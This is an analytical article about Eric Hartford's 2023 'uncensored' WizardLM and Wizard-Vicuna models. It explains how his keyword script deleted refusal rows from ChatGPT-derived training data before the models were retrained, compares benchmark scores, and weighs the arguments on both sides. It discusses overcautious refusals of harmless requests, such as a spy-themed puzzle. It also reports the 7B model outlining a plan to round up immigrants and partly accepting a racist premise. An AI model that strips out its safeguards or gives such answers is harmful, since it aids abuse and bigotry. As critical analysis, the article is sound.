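# Eric Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored and Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored models (2023)

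## The 2023 releases and the models behind them

WizardLM-Uncensored and Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored are two families of chat models that the software engineer Eric Hartford published in 2023. Hartford took two public sets of training examples, deleted the answers in which a chatbot declined a request or lectured the user, and trained Meta's language model LLaMA on the rest. His label "uncensored" describes his aim rather than a measured property. He released the models as open weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, so anyone could download the parameters, run the models at home and train them further.

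Several groups had already released small imitations of ChatGPT that spring, and most of these reproduced its refusals along with its helpfulness. Hartford's models offered much the same abilities with fewer refusals. He explained his method in *Uncensored Models* because, he wrote, "many people are asking me how I did it".

Hartford, who says he has 25 years of experience as a software engineer, began blogging again on 20 March 2023 to write about learning machine learning. His blog had had no new posts since 2017. He released his first uncensored model within seven weeks and later became better known for a series called Dolphin.

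### How a refusal gets into a LLaMA model

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Its developers take a very large amount of text and adjust the model's parameters until it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023 under a licence that ruled out commercial use, is a base model. It has learned a great deal of information, but when given a request, it may write more text in the same style instead of answering.

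Instruction tuning closes that gap by training the base model further on pairs of instructions and answers. For an instruction x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the whole answer, which makes that answer more probable after that instruction. The formula does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so if the answer in the training data is an apology, training makes the apology more probable.

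Writing tens of thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so the makers of the early LLaMA chatbots got them from OpenAI's models. According to Hartford, ChatGPT declined some of the questions or answered them evasively, those replies went into the dataset like any other answers, and the new model learned from them when to refuse and how to word it. The new model could therefore refuse requests without its developers having to decide which ones it should refuse.

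Hartford's example comes from the WizardLM data. The instruction is a word puzzle in which the reader is a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotes about success. In the recorded answer, the assistant says it "cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". The puzzle is impossible because the message has thirteen letters and the list has five quotes, but the answer does not mention that. Training on this pair teaches a model to refuse spy stories without teaching it to check whether a puzzle can be solved.

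OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The LLaMA chatbots discussed here skipped RLHF and instead learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers.

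Hartford's account of how models acquired ChatGPT's alignment is correct for WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna. He also includes Alpaca, Stanford University's early LLaMA chatbot, but its 52,000 training answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

### WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna

The paper *WizardLM* (2023), written partly during an internship at Microsoft, argues that human-written instructions are expensive and that too few of them are hard. It introduces Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites easy instructions into harder ones. The authors used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT API, and began with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, which had been generated from 175 human-written ones.

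In each round, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five of them make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. The prompt for adding constraints allows only 10 to 20 extra words at a time, because the authors feared that a sudden jump in difficulty would hurt the trained model. Then gpt-3.5-turbo answers the resulting instruction. Four rounds and 624,000 requests to OpenAI produced 250,000 instructions, from which the authors sampled 70,000 to train LLaMA 7B, which has seven billion parameters.

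After each rewrite, the program checks whether the new instruction is usable and rejects any whose answer contains the word "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words. Such an answer was meant to indicate that the model had found the instruction too difficult. The rule must also have caught many ordinary refusals, so the WizardLM data had already been through a crude refusal filter before Hartford worked on it. The answer to the spy puzzle is well under 80 words but doesn't contain "sorry", which would explain why it wasn't rejected.

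The resulting model, WizardLM, whose refusals Hartford set out to remove, was good for its size. Ten annotators ranked answers to 218 test instructions without knowing which model had written them. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points above that of Vicuna, the strongest of the earlier LLaMA chatbots in the comparison. Against ChatGPT, it won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 40.8%, but on the hardest instructions it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

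Wizard-Vicuna combines WizardLM with Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna* describes a LLaMA model trained on conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. This data includes whole conversations, with follow-up questions and corrections, while WizardLM's data pairs each instruction with a single answer. Hartford tried Vicuna on 5 April 2023, found it much better than Alpaca, and asked its makers for the data so that he could train larger versions and add material of his own.

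A developer with the username melodysdreamj combined the two approaches. The original model's description page on Hugging Face contains little more than some benchmark scores and a link to the project, WizardVicunaLM. SourcePulse's catalogue entry, *WizardVicunaLM*, describes the project as an experiment that uses WizardLM's method of expanding instructions in depth and turns the material into continuous conversation. According to *Wizard Vicunaについて調べたメモ*, a set of Japanese notes on the project, the developer had GPT-3.5 write various continuations of a conversation's opening, then trained on the result with FastChat, Vicuna's software. OpenAI's model was therefore used to produce both the expanded instructions and the conversations, and either step could have introduced refusals.

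### The releases

Hartford released at least twelve models between early May and early August 2023. He published them on Hugging Face under the account name ehartford, and the repositories have since appeared under the names Cognitive Computations and QuixiAI. The best evidence of a model's release date is the first entry in its repository's change log. For Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023), that entry is dated 9 May. Change logs also give release dates for *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* (2023), *Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored* (2023) and the three models that Hartford labelled V1.0: *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored* (2023), *WizardLM-13B-V1.0-Uncensored* (2023) and *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored* (2023).

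Other dates rest on indirect evidence. A Hugging Face user called TheBloke specialised in quantized copies of other people's models, which store the parameters at lower precision so that the models fit on ordinary computers. Hartford had compared quantization to JPEG compression, in that it loses a little quality but saves a lot of memory. TheBloke opened a repository for one such copy, *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GGML* (2023), on 5 May, so Hartford's first model was presumably out by then. TheBloke's *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored-HF* (2023) and *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7B-GPTQ* (2023) give the latest possible release dates for two more models, and a Hugging Face user's demo gives one for a third. The dates for the remaining two come from the model-hosting service Featherless, in *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored* (2023) and *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* (2023).

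| Date in 2023 | Uncensored model | Base model | Data that Hartford filtered | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 5 May | WizardLM 7B | LLaMA 7B | WizardLM 70k | TheBloke's copy |
| 9 May | WizardLM 13B | LLaMA 13B | WizardLM 70k | first log entry |
| by 13 May | Wizard-Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B | Wizard-Vicuna 70k | TheBloke's copy |
| 18 May | Wizard-Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 7B | Wizard-Vicuna 70k | Featherless |
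| 22 May | WizardLM 30B | LLaMA 30B | WizardLM 70k | first log entry |
| 30 May | Wizard-Vicuna 30B | LLaMA 30B | Wizard-Vicuna 70k | first log entry |
| by 1 June | WizardLM Falcon 7B | Falcon-7B | WizardLM | TheBloke's copy |
| by 3 June | WizardLM Falcon 40B | Falcon-40B | WizardLM | user's demo |
| 18 June | WizardLM V1.0 7B | LLaMA 7B | WizardLM V2 196k | first log entry |
| 20 June | WizardLM V1.0 13B | LLaMA 13B | WizardLM V2 196k | first log entry |
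| 24 June | WizardLM V1.0 33B | LLaMA 30B | WizardLM V2 196k | first log entry |
| 6 August | WizardLM 1.0 Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | WizardLM V1.0 | Featherless |

The 70k and 196k in the dataset names are not the sizes of the datasets after filtering. Confusingly, Hartford's filtered files have "unfiltered" in their names.

The V1.0 models are retrainings of a later WizardLM version on a larger dataset. The two Falcon models were trained on the WizardLM data but used a different base model, since the same filtered examples could be used to train any base model. Azure AI's *tiiuae-falcon-40b* describes Falcon-40B as the work of the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained it on a trillion tokens and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, without LLaMA's ban on commercial use.

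The labels on these models are sometimes wrong or confusing. The card of Cognitive Computations' *Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored* calls the model "wizard-vicuna-13b", apparently a leftover from the smaller model's card. The card of *Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored* has "wizard-vicuna-13b trained against LLaMA-7B", which makes sense only if "wizard-vicuna-13b" refers to the recipe and not the size. *Wizard Vicuna Uncensored*, an entry in Ollama's popular catalogue of models for home use, gives Llama 2 as the base of all three Wizard-Vicuna sizes and, in the next sentence, LLaMA-7B. Neither can be right for all three. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, after the models had appeared, and the 13B and 30B models are too big to have started from LLaMA-7B. "30B" and "33B" both refer to the LLaMA model with about 32.5 billion parameters.

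Hartford's blog dates his essay to 15 May, but the essay's list of models includes the 30B WizardLM, whose repository opened a week later. He must have added that link afterwards.

### What the model cards promised

According to the card of QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, Hartford wanted to produce a version of WizardLM without "alignment built-in". Others could then add alignment "of any sort" themselves, for example with "a RLHF LoRA". The same text appears on the cards of QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* and Hugging Face's *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b*, and Hartford pasted it onto the Wizard-Vicuna cards without changing the name WizardLM. By "alignment" he means the refusals, warnings and value judgments that a chat model has learned. Researchers usually use the word more broadly, for the whole problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend.

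LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed to retrain a large model. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary retraining changes every number in such a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The correction fits in a small separate file, which a user can attach to the model, remove or replace.

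An "RLHF LoRA" would be a small add-on trained on human preferences, and a church, a company or a single user could attach its own. Hartford's releases came without one. The model cards only suggest the idea to others, though Hartford later developed it under the name "composable alignment".

In the model cards, Hartford also warns that "an uncensored model has no guardrails". He writes that users are responsible for what they do with the model, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car, and that publishing its output is the same as publishing their own words.

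By June Hartford had become more modest about what the filtering could achieve. On the card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, he gives the aim as "to reduce refusals, avoidance, and bias" and says the model "will be more compliant" than the original. He adds that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so "there's no such thing as a 'truly uncensored' model". This fits how the models were made. A base model learns moral opinions, and examples of people declining to help, from its training text, and deleting answers from the instruction data doesn't change that earlier training. The card still includes the line about having no guardrails, which works as a disclaimer but, as a description of the model, conflicts with what Hartford wrote a few lines above it.

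## How the refusals were filtered out and what changed

Hartford's strategy was to remove as many refusals and biased answers from the data as he could, then train a model on the rest in the same way the original was trained. He described the process for WizardLM and said it was the same for Vicuna or any other model.

### The phrase list

Somebody had already written a script to clean Vicuna's training conversations in this way. Hartford, who doesn't name the author, rewrote it for WizardLM's file, in which every row holds one instruction and one answer. The script searches each answer for a long list of phrases and drops the whole row if it finds any of them. Hartford doesn't mention anyone checking the dropped rows.

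In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison worked out what the script had removed. He loaded the original file and Hartford's filtered dataset into a database and selected every row whose instruction appeared only in the original. The original has 70,000 rows and the filtered dataset has 54,974, about 21% fewer. Willison's query found 15,026 missing rows, exactly the difference, which fits a script that only deletes rows.

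Willison then read random samples of ten removed rows and soon found some that seemed to have been removed by accident. He guessed that the script dropped every answer containing "sorry". When he found the script, "I'm sorry," was on its list, along with many other phrases. Some were typical openings of a refusal, such as "I cannot assist", but others were ordinary words, such as "respectful" and "morally".

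One of the removed rows is the spy puzzle from Hartford's essay, in which the assistant declines to hide a message in a list of quotes because espionage is unethical. The script catches it because the answer contains "I cannot assist". The request is harmless, and few people would want a chatbot to learn from that refusal. But the script deletes the row without adding a better answer, so the removal doesn't teach the model that the puzzle is impossible.

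The second row, which Willison found, contains a request for the most frequent digit in a given text. It includes no text and adds "The answer is 1041", which isn't a digit. In the recorded answer, the assistant apologises and asks for the text. This is about the best reply available and has nothing to do with ethics, but the script dropped it because of the apology. A model trained on fewer such replies may be more likely to invent an answer when a question can't be answered as it stands.

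The rule in the *WizardLM* paper should have removed the digit row before the data reached Hartford, since the answer contains "sorry" and is well under 80 words. The row may have survived because the rule was applied only to rewritten instructions, before Alpaca's original ones were merged in.

Ordinary words on the list cause more mistakes of this kind. "Respectful" is presumably there because ChatGPT often ended a lecture by recommending respect. But an answer that drafts a complaint to a landlord or explains table manners abroad may well contain the word too, and a plain text search also finds it inside "disrespectful". "Morally" turns up in plot summaries and in philosophy. "I'm an" matches "I'm an AI", but it also matches dialogue such as "I'm an engineer" or "I'm angry".

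The file sizes suggest that such mistakes were common. The removed rows take up 34 megabytes, or about 2,260 bytes each, while the rows that Hartford kept average about 1,730 bytes. Refusals tend to be short (the one to the spy puzzle has 30 words), so if the removed rows were mostly refusals, they should have been shorter on average than the rest, unless the instructions that provoked them were unusually long. More likely, the script removed many complete essays and stories because of a single word, since a long answer has more chances to contain a listed phrase. Willison didn't count the mistakes. Refusals must have made up less than the 21% of the data that Hartford removed, perhaps much less.

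### Why the script could not find bias

Hartford also wanted to remove "biased answers", but a list of phrases is of little use for finding them. Refusals are easier to match because ChatGPT declined requests in much the same words, while a biased answer may contain none of the listed phrases. The script would keep such an answer even if it described a tax reform and left out every argument against it, but would remove an even-handed answer that ended by calling for respectful debate.

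Finding bias in an answer requires comparing it with an idea of what an unbiased answer would be. A commenter on Hartford's essay made this point, asking how one could know that an answer was biased and whether removing it would just push the model in some other direction. The script does push the model in a direction, because answers that discuss ethics are more likely than others to contain "morally" or "respectful". The filtered dataset therefore has less discussion of ethics in general, including discussion that contains no lecture. The script reliably removes a certain style of disclaimer, but any political slant that gpt-3.5-turbo expressed in other words stayed in the data.

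### How much of Wizard-Vicuna's data went

For Wizard-Vicuna the count is less certain. *UNCENSORED DATASET*, LorenzoM29's list of datasets on Hugging Face, includes a copy of the filtered conversations with 34,600 rows. The copy belongs to another user, George Sung, who trained a model on it. FriendliAI's *open llama 7b qlora uncensored* traces that model's data to Hartford's file. If Sung did not change the file, and if the "70k" in its name is roughly the number of conversations before filtering, Hartford removed about half of them.

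A loss of half would be plausible even if individual replies were no more likely to contain a listed phrase than WizardLM's, because each row here is a conversation with several replies. Suppose that each reply has a 21% chance of containing a listed phrase, as in the WizardLM data, and that one match is enough to remove the conversation. If the replies are independent, a conversation with three replies has a 0.79³, or about 49%, chance of being kept. Replies in the same conversation aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

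### Retraining on what was left

One person could retrain the 7B model in a weekend on a rented machine. Hartford rented one with four A100 GPUs from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and training took "maybe 26 hours", or roughly 104 GPU-hours. The true figure was somewhat higher, because a bug stopped the software from saving the finished model and he had to restart several times from intermediate copies. WizardLM had used eight V100s, an older and slower chip, for 70 hours.

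Hartford stayed close to the original training method. He used WizardLM's published training code, with the same learning rate, maximum length and three passes through the data. For Wizard-Vicuna, a settings file in Cognitive Computations' *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored* shows that he trained with FastChat, the software used to train the original Wizard-Vicuna. The fewer other things he changed, the more of any difference between his models and the originals can be attributed to the filter.

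The filter changes how the model learns to respond by removing refusals, without adding harmful answers to the data. Suppose that 100 rows contain requests for violent crime fiction and that 30 of the answers are refusals. A model that fits this data well will refuse about 30% of similar requests. If Hartford deletes the 30 refusals, the assistant writes the story in all 70 remaining rows, and the model will nearly always write it. When a request resembles nothing in the data, the model generalizes from about 55,000 rows in which the assistant almost always does as the user asks. It can therefore answer a dangerous question without having seen a dangerous answer during instruction tuning, if the base model learned the relevant facts earlier.

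Deleting refusals doesn't train the model against refusing, though. In RLHF, raters can mark a refusal as the worse of two answers, but nothing in Hartford's data marks declining as a mistake. The data still contains refusals that use none of the listed phrases, and the model retains whatever the base model learned about declining and disapproving from its original training text. Hartford therefore conceded that no LLaMA model is "truly uncensored", and he repeated this on Cognitive Computations' card for the Llama 2 model released in August.

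### Did the models refuse less?

Hartford's essay includes one test prompt, a request for a string of obscene insults. He prints ChatGPT's refusal and tells readers that they will find WizardLM-Uncensored "much more compliant", but he doesn't print its answer or give a refusal rate. He compares his model with ChatGPT rather than with the original WizardLM, so the example can't show how much of the difference came from filtering out the refusals.

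For 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* (2023), a reporter tried the 7B model on two questions that ChatGPT refused to answer. When asked for a plan to round up a religious minority, Hartford's model gave a general outline, but for rounding up undocumented immigrants instead. The second question was based on the premise that some races are less intelligent than others. The model called the topic controversial, then partly accepted the premise.

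The reporter put the same two questions to a model from Dolphin, Hartford's later series. The Dolphin model explained what was wrong with the first request, gave some general ideas when pressed, and rejected the premise of the second question as a myth. Hartford had labelled both models "uncensored", but they behaved quite differently, so the label is a poor guide to what a given model will write. Dolphin's reply to the second question disagreed with the premise without refusing to answer, and it was more accurate than WizardLM-7B-Uncensored's.

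These trials show that the filtered model would answer some questions that ChatGPT wouldn't, but they give little indication of how often. To measure the filter's effect, one would give the same few hundred requests to both WizardLM and Hartford's version of it and count the refusals. The requests should include harmless ones that look suspicious, like the spy puzzle, because refusing fewer of those is a clear improvement, whereas critics worry about the model refusing fewer dangerous requests. Neither Hartford nor 404 Media ran such a test. Given how the training works, the filtered models probably refuse less than the originals, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

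### The "alignment tax"

Some writers in 2023 also claimed that uncensored models were more capable. Their claim rests on the idea of an alignment tax, the general ability a model loses when its developers train it to be harmless. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* cited the 13B Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, which ranked near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models by automatic tests. In Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, Nathan Lambert wrote that the uncensored Wizard models "really do outperform the base versions" on such tests, apparently meaning the Wizard models trained on unfiltered data, not LLaMA. Neither article gives scores for the same model trained with and without the filter.

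Most of Analytics India Magazine's evidence concerns the effect of RLHF on GPT-4. Its best-known example comes from the Microsoft researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who asked successive versions of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn and saw the drawings get worse after safety training. RLHF may well have this effect, but WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna never went through it, so any alignment tax on them would have to arise in some other way.

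The closest thing to a direct comparison is between the original 13B Wizard-Vicuna and Hartford's version. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automatic post on the original model's page, lists the original's leaderboard scores, and QuixiAI's *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored* lists those of Hartford's version.

| Test | What it asks for | Original | Uncensored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
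| ARC | school science | 54.69 | 58.96 | +4.27 |
| HellaSwag | the most sensible continuation of a text | 79.18 | 81.95 | +2.77 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 48.88 | 47.92 | −0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding popular misconceptions | 49.62 | 51.69 | +2.07 |
| Winogrande | working out what a word refers to | 74.82 | 75.69 | +0.87 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 9.17 | 8.64 | −0.53 |
| DROP | counting and sorting facts from a passage | 10.13 | 21.79 | +11.66 |
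| Average | | 46.64 | 49.52 | +2.88 |

The uncensored model leads by 2.88 points on average, but more than half of that lead comes from DROP, a test whose scoring was faulty. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that the scoring program marked a correct number as wrong if a line break followed it. The program also cut answers off at the first full stop, which made every decimal number wrong, and it penalised good models that kept writing after the answer. A large gap on DROP can therefore reflect how two models end their answers rather than how well they read. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking, and without it the lead shrinks to 1.4 points.

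When Lambert wrote in June, the ranking used only the first four tests in the table, on which the uncensored model leads by 2.0 points. The claim that it scored higher than its original was therefore true, but the margin was small. Some of the differences amount to very few questions. On GSM8K, the original solved seven more of the 1,319 problems. On ARC, where the gap is wider, the uncensored model answered 50 more of the 1,172 questions correctly. Each model was also trained only once, and a second run on the same data would have given somewhat different scores.

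Model size makes a bigger difference than this. Hugging Face's scores, excluding DROP, average 44.92 for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and 48.48 for the 13B version, which Hartford trained on the same filtered dataset.

Other comparisons don't favour the uncensored models so clearly. WizardLM-13B 1.0, which Hartford hadn't filtered, averages 54.93 according to Hugging Face, over six points more than WizardLM-13B-Uncensored. But the 1.0 model is probably the later WizardLM version, with different training data, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the filter. Hartford's retraining of the later version from Llama 2 averages 55.14, almost the same as the unfiltered model, but it benefited from a newer base model. Its model card also lists an average of 49.31, which includes the DROP test. The same model's average can therefore differ by nearly six points depending on whether it dates from before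 or after Hugging Face removed that test.

If the filter did improve Wizard-Vicuna a little, the reason can't simply be that the model stopped refusing to answer test questions. The model can't refuse on five of the seven tests, because the testing program supplies the possible answers and checks which one the model rates as most probable. Only GSM8K and DROP require written answers. The original model scores slightly higher on GSM8K, and DROP's scores are unreliable.

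Another possible explanation is that the filter removed bad training examples. The WizardLM paper had treated short apologies as a sign of a failed instruction, and the digit row is an example. Hartford's script removed these failures along with the refusals. Training on fewer broken questions could improve a model whether or not it refuses questions about espionage. To separate the two effects, one could train one model without the moral refusals and another without the failed answers. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of rows at random, would show how much the scores change without the filter.

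## Hartford's case for uncensored models and the objections

In his essay, Hartford asks whether all models should have alignment, by which he means learned refusals and value judgments, and answers "yes and no". He grants that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He writes that a popular chatbot anyone can reach on the web should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, and that refusals also protect the company that runs it from legal and political trouble. He then gives four reasons, none of them greater capability, why uncensored models should exist as well. They concern cultural diversity, legitimate uses that refusals block, control over one's own computer, and the need for a neutral model to which others can add their own values.

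Hartford tells people who oppose uncensored models altogether that they are "probably on the wrong blog". He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for a rebuttal because he expected "civil discourse" from it and "shrill demagoguery" from human opponents. He published the answer in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, along with a counter-rebuttal that he also had GPT-4 write. He saw some validity on both sides but called his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct". Because GPT-4 wrote both texts at his request, neither is evidence of what anyone believes, but the exchange covers most of the common objections.

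### Whose values a model should have

Hartford observes that ChatGPT "generally is aligned with American popular culture", respects American law and leans liberal and progressive. He supports the political claim with links to articles from the Brookings Institution, Fox News, the New York Post and The Decoder. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up the same outlook, wherever people use them. Hartford thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own model. He adds that even if there were one correct alignment, there is no reason it should be OpenAI's.

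Some later evidence supports his worry. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* summarises an Associated Press report on a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The board asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticising various leaders and governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive government, the kind that already suppresses criticism. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), the free-speech researcher Jordi Calvet-Bademunt argues that as more people get their information from chatbots, heavy restrictions on the answers narrow the range of views they come across.

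One objection in GPT-4's rebuttal is that a hate group might want a model too. Hartford's phrase "every demographic and interest group" covers hate groups, and his essay sets no limit. The counter-rebuttal's answer is that the police should deal with extremists and that restricting the tool could suppress controversial ideas. That is reasonable for groups that commit crimes, but it does little about propaganda, much of which is legal in the United States. Hartford could reply that letting people choose their values doesn't oblige anyone to help every group, but he helped every group himself by letting anyone download his models.

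The releases also don't provide the separate models for each group that Hartford's argument calls for. A model for Muslims or for Republicans would need answers that reflect their views, but Hartford only deleted answers. Any slant in the gpt-3.5-turbo answers he kept is still there. Every group got the same model with fewer refusals, and each would have to add its own values.

Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data, defended openness for a different reason. She told 404 Media that outsiders can at least inspect open datasets, even bad ones, whereas it is difficult to know what is going on with OpenAI. Willison did this kind of inspection when he counted the rows that Hartford deleted. But her argument supports publishing data and models whether or not the models refuse requests.

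### Fiction, roleplay and curiosity

Hartford's second argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, as in Game of Thrones, and many aligned models won't help write them. He also defends erotic roleplay as legal and fair, whatever other people think of it. Finally, he writes that being curious about how bombs are made is "completely different" from making one, and that no law forbids the knowledge.

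The novelist is the easiest case to accept, because refusing to write a murder scene hinders the writer and usually protects nobody. But the example supports a narrower filter than the one Hartford used. He could have deleted refusals to write violent scenes and kept refusals to give instructions for real violence. His script couldn't separate the two because it searched for phrases in the answers and didn't check what the user had asked.

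Erotic roleplay without any limits is harder to defend. Weiss and Sternlicht report in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* that some AI sex companions portray children. Hartford defends only legal uses, but a model that rarely refuses won't restrict its users to those.

Hartford's bomb example is consistent with his concession about public chatbots, that spreading such information "is not a worthy goal", only if a private computer is a special case. Even there, a curious person and a dangerous one can type the same question, and the model can't tell them apart, so whoever trains it has to choose between frustrating the first and helping the second. Answering is clearly better for most subjects, because so many people are curious and the possible harm is so small, but for a few, one misuse could be bad enough to justify refusing everybody. WNYC's *These AI models are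 free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

Hartford told 404 Media in reply that "the information is already in the base model". This is true in that his filtering added no dangerous facts, but getting a usable answer out of a base model takes some skill. Instruction tuning makes the same information much easier to reach, which is why people want instruction-tuned models.

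### "It's my computer"

Hartford's third argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster toasts when he wants, his car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants. He doesn't see why an AI on his own machine should argue with him or decide whether to answer him.

GPT-4's rebuttal is that the analogy is flawed because AI can have far-reaching effects on society and a toaster can't. That is true of toasters, but a car or a knife can kill someone, and nobody expects a knife to refuse to cut. The counter-rebuttal is therefore based on cars, with the argument that we respond to bad driving by making rules and punishing those who break them, not by stopping everyone from driving.

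Cars are an awkward example for Hartford, though, because most countries make drivers pass a test and register their vehicles, and make manufacturers fit safety equipment. Nobody needs a licence to download WizardLM-Uncensored. Punishing misuse also depends on finding out about it, and WNYC points out that developers can't monitor what people ask a model that runs on users' own computers.

Ownership gives Hartford a good claim to retrain a model at home and use it as he likes, which few critics dispute. It doesn't settle whether he should give the result to strangers, because the effects then reach beyond his own computer. His argument is stronger against the particular refusals he removed. OpenAI had chosen them for its own public service, and nobody had decided that a person running WizardLM at home needed them.

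### Composable alignment

Hartford's fourth argument concerns composable alignment, his proposal on Cognitive Computations' model cards that whoever runs a model should add values to it as a separate layer, such as a LoRA. He argues that this has to start from an unaligned model because otherwise "we have nothing to build alignment on top of".

"I do not oppose alignment," Hartford told 404 Media. He thinks it belongs with service providers, so that a Catholic charity, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A can each have their own AI. The charity and Planned Parenthood, for example, would presumably want their AIs to give very different answers to someone asking where to get an abortion. This fits his concession about public chatbots, which would still have protections, chosen by the company running the service.

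Hartford had thought about safeguards before he released any uncensored models. In a post of 30 March 2023, he listed eight components of a ChatGPT clone, including tools for fine-tuning and alignment and a separate moderation system to catch unethical or illegal responses. With this design, a provider could add safeguards both inside the model and around it.

Hartford overstates the need for an unaligned starting point, because developers can also retrain a model that already refuses requests. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that most safety training uses thousands of times less computing power than the original training, and that undoing it will probably remain possible as long as this is true. A Catholic charity could start from the ordinary WizardLM and train away the refusals it didn't want. Starting from Hartford's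 version would save it some work, but it isn't necessary.

Hartford's version isn't neutral either, as he admitted on a later Hugging Face model card. The filtered dataset also teaches the model to comply, so anyone adding an alignment layer has to work against that tendency wherever they want the model to refuse.

The bigger problem is that a removable layer protects only some people. A visitor to the charity's website can't detach the layer because the charity controls the model, but someone who downloads the model can leave it off. Composable alignment is therefore a sensible way to give different services different values, but it doesn't stop a person from using the model without alignment.

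Ordinary refusals in an open model have much the same weakness. Lambert calls building safety into parameters that anyone can retrain "a hollow approach" that protects a company from liability but does little against malicious use. On this view, Hartford removed little protection when he removed the refusals. However, his release let people download a compliant WizardLM instead of having to filter the data and retrain the model themselves.

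### Helpful first, harmless later

Lambert had argued in Interconnects in early June 2023 that open models were improving much faster in helpfulness, meaning how well they do what the user wants, than in harmlessness. The popular leaderboards measured only helpfulness. But a model that can answer more requests can also answer more harmful ones, unless its developers act to prevent this. He cited Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, then about a week old, as an example of a model released with little more than a warning. He expected people to put such models into products despite the warning once they were good enough.

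Lambert compared these releases with an Anthropic method that also starts with a helpful model. Anthropic's researchers first use RLHF to make the chatbot more helpful. They then have a model judge answers against written principles, a technique called Constitutional AI. They use those judgments to train a new scoring model that rewards both harmlessness and helpfulness, and use that model in another round of reinforcement learning.

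According to Lambert, open developers were still at the first step. They had models that could follow instructions but no good model for scoring helpfulness, and he was still waiting for a great model trained with RLHF outside Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that uncensored models followed the logic of making a model helpful first, but added, "I don't know if it agrees with the spirit of the work".

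His doubt seems justified. Anthropic treated the merely helpful model as an intermediate stage, whereas Hartford published his for anyone to use and left the next stage to others. Hartford's model cards suggest an RLHF add-on at a time when, on Lambert's account, open developers had barely got RLHF to work. Replacing the refusals with a well-tested set of values would have taken a lot more data, money and expertise than deleting them, which one person could do in a weekend.

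Lambert wanted leaderboards to include a test of bias, fairness or alignment, and wanted more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. He also suggested that Hugging Face could offer RLHF as a service to developers before they uploaded their models. He didn't know who would pay for this. He also noted that red-teaming can be unpleasant, and that companies pass much of the unpleasant work to lower-income workers.

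One reader on Interconnects (2023) replied that it was already too late, because capable open models existed and developers who disliked Hugging Face's rules would host their models elsewhere. The reader also doubted that people could agree on what was harmless, and cited the Republican politician Ron DeSantis as someone whose idea of harmlessness would hardly overlap with the reader's own. Hartford also appeals to inevitability, writing "Even Google knows this is inevitable" and linking to a leaked Google memo about competition from open models.

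This kind of argument shows that somebody would probably have released such models, but not that releasing them sooner or making them easier to get does no harm. Lambert accepted that people would argue endlessly about what counts as a harm, but he thought community norms, and eventually some regulation, could prevent the most obvious ones. He considered even such "small wins" worthwhile.

### The licence dispute on Hugging Face

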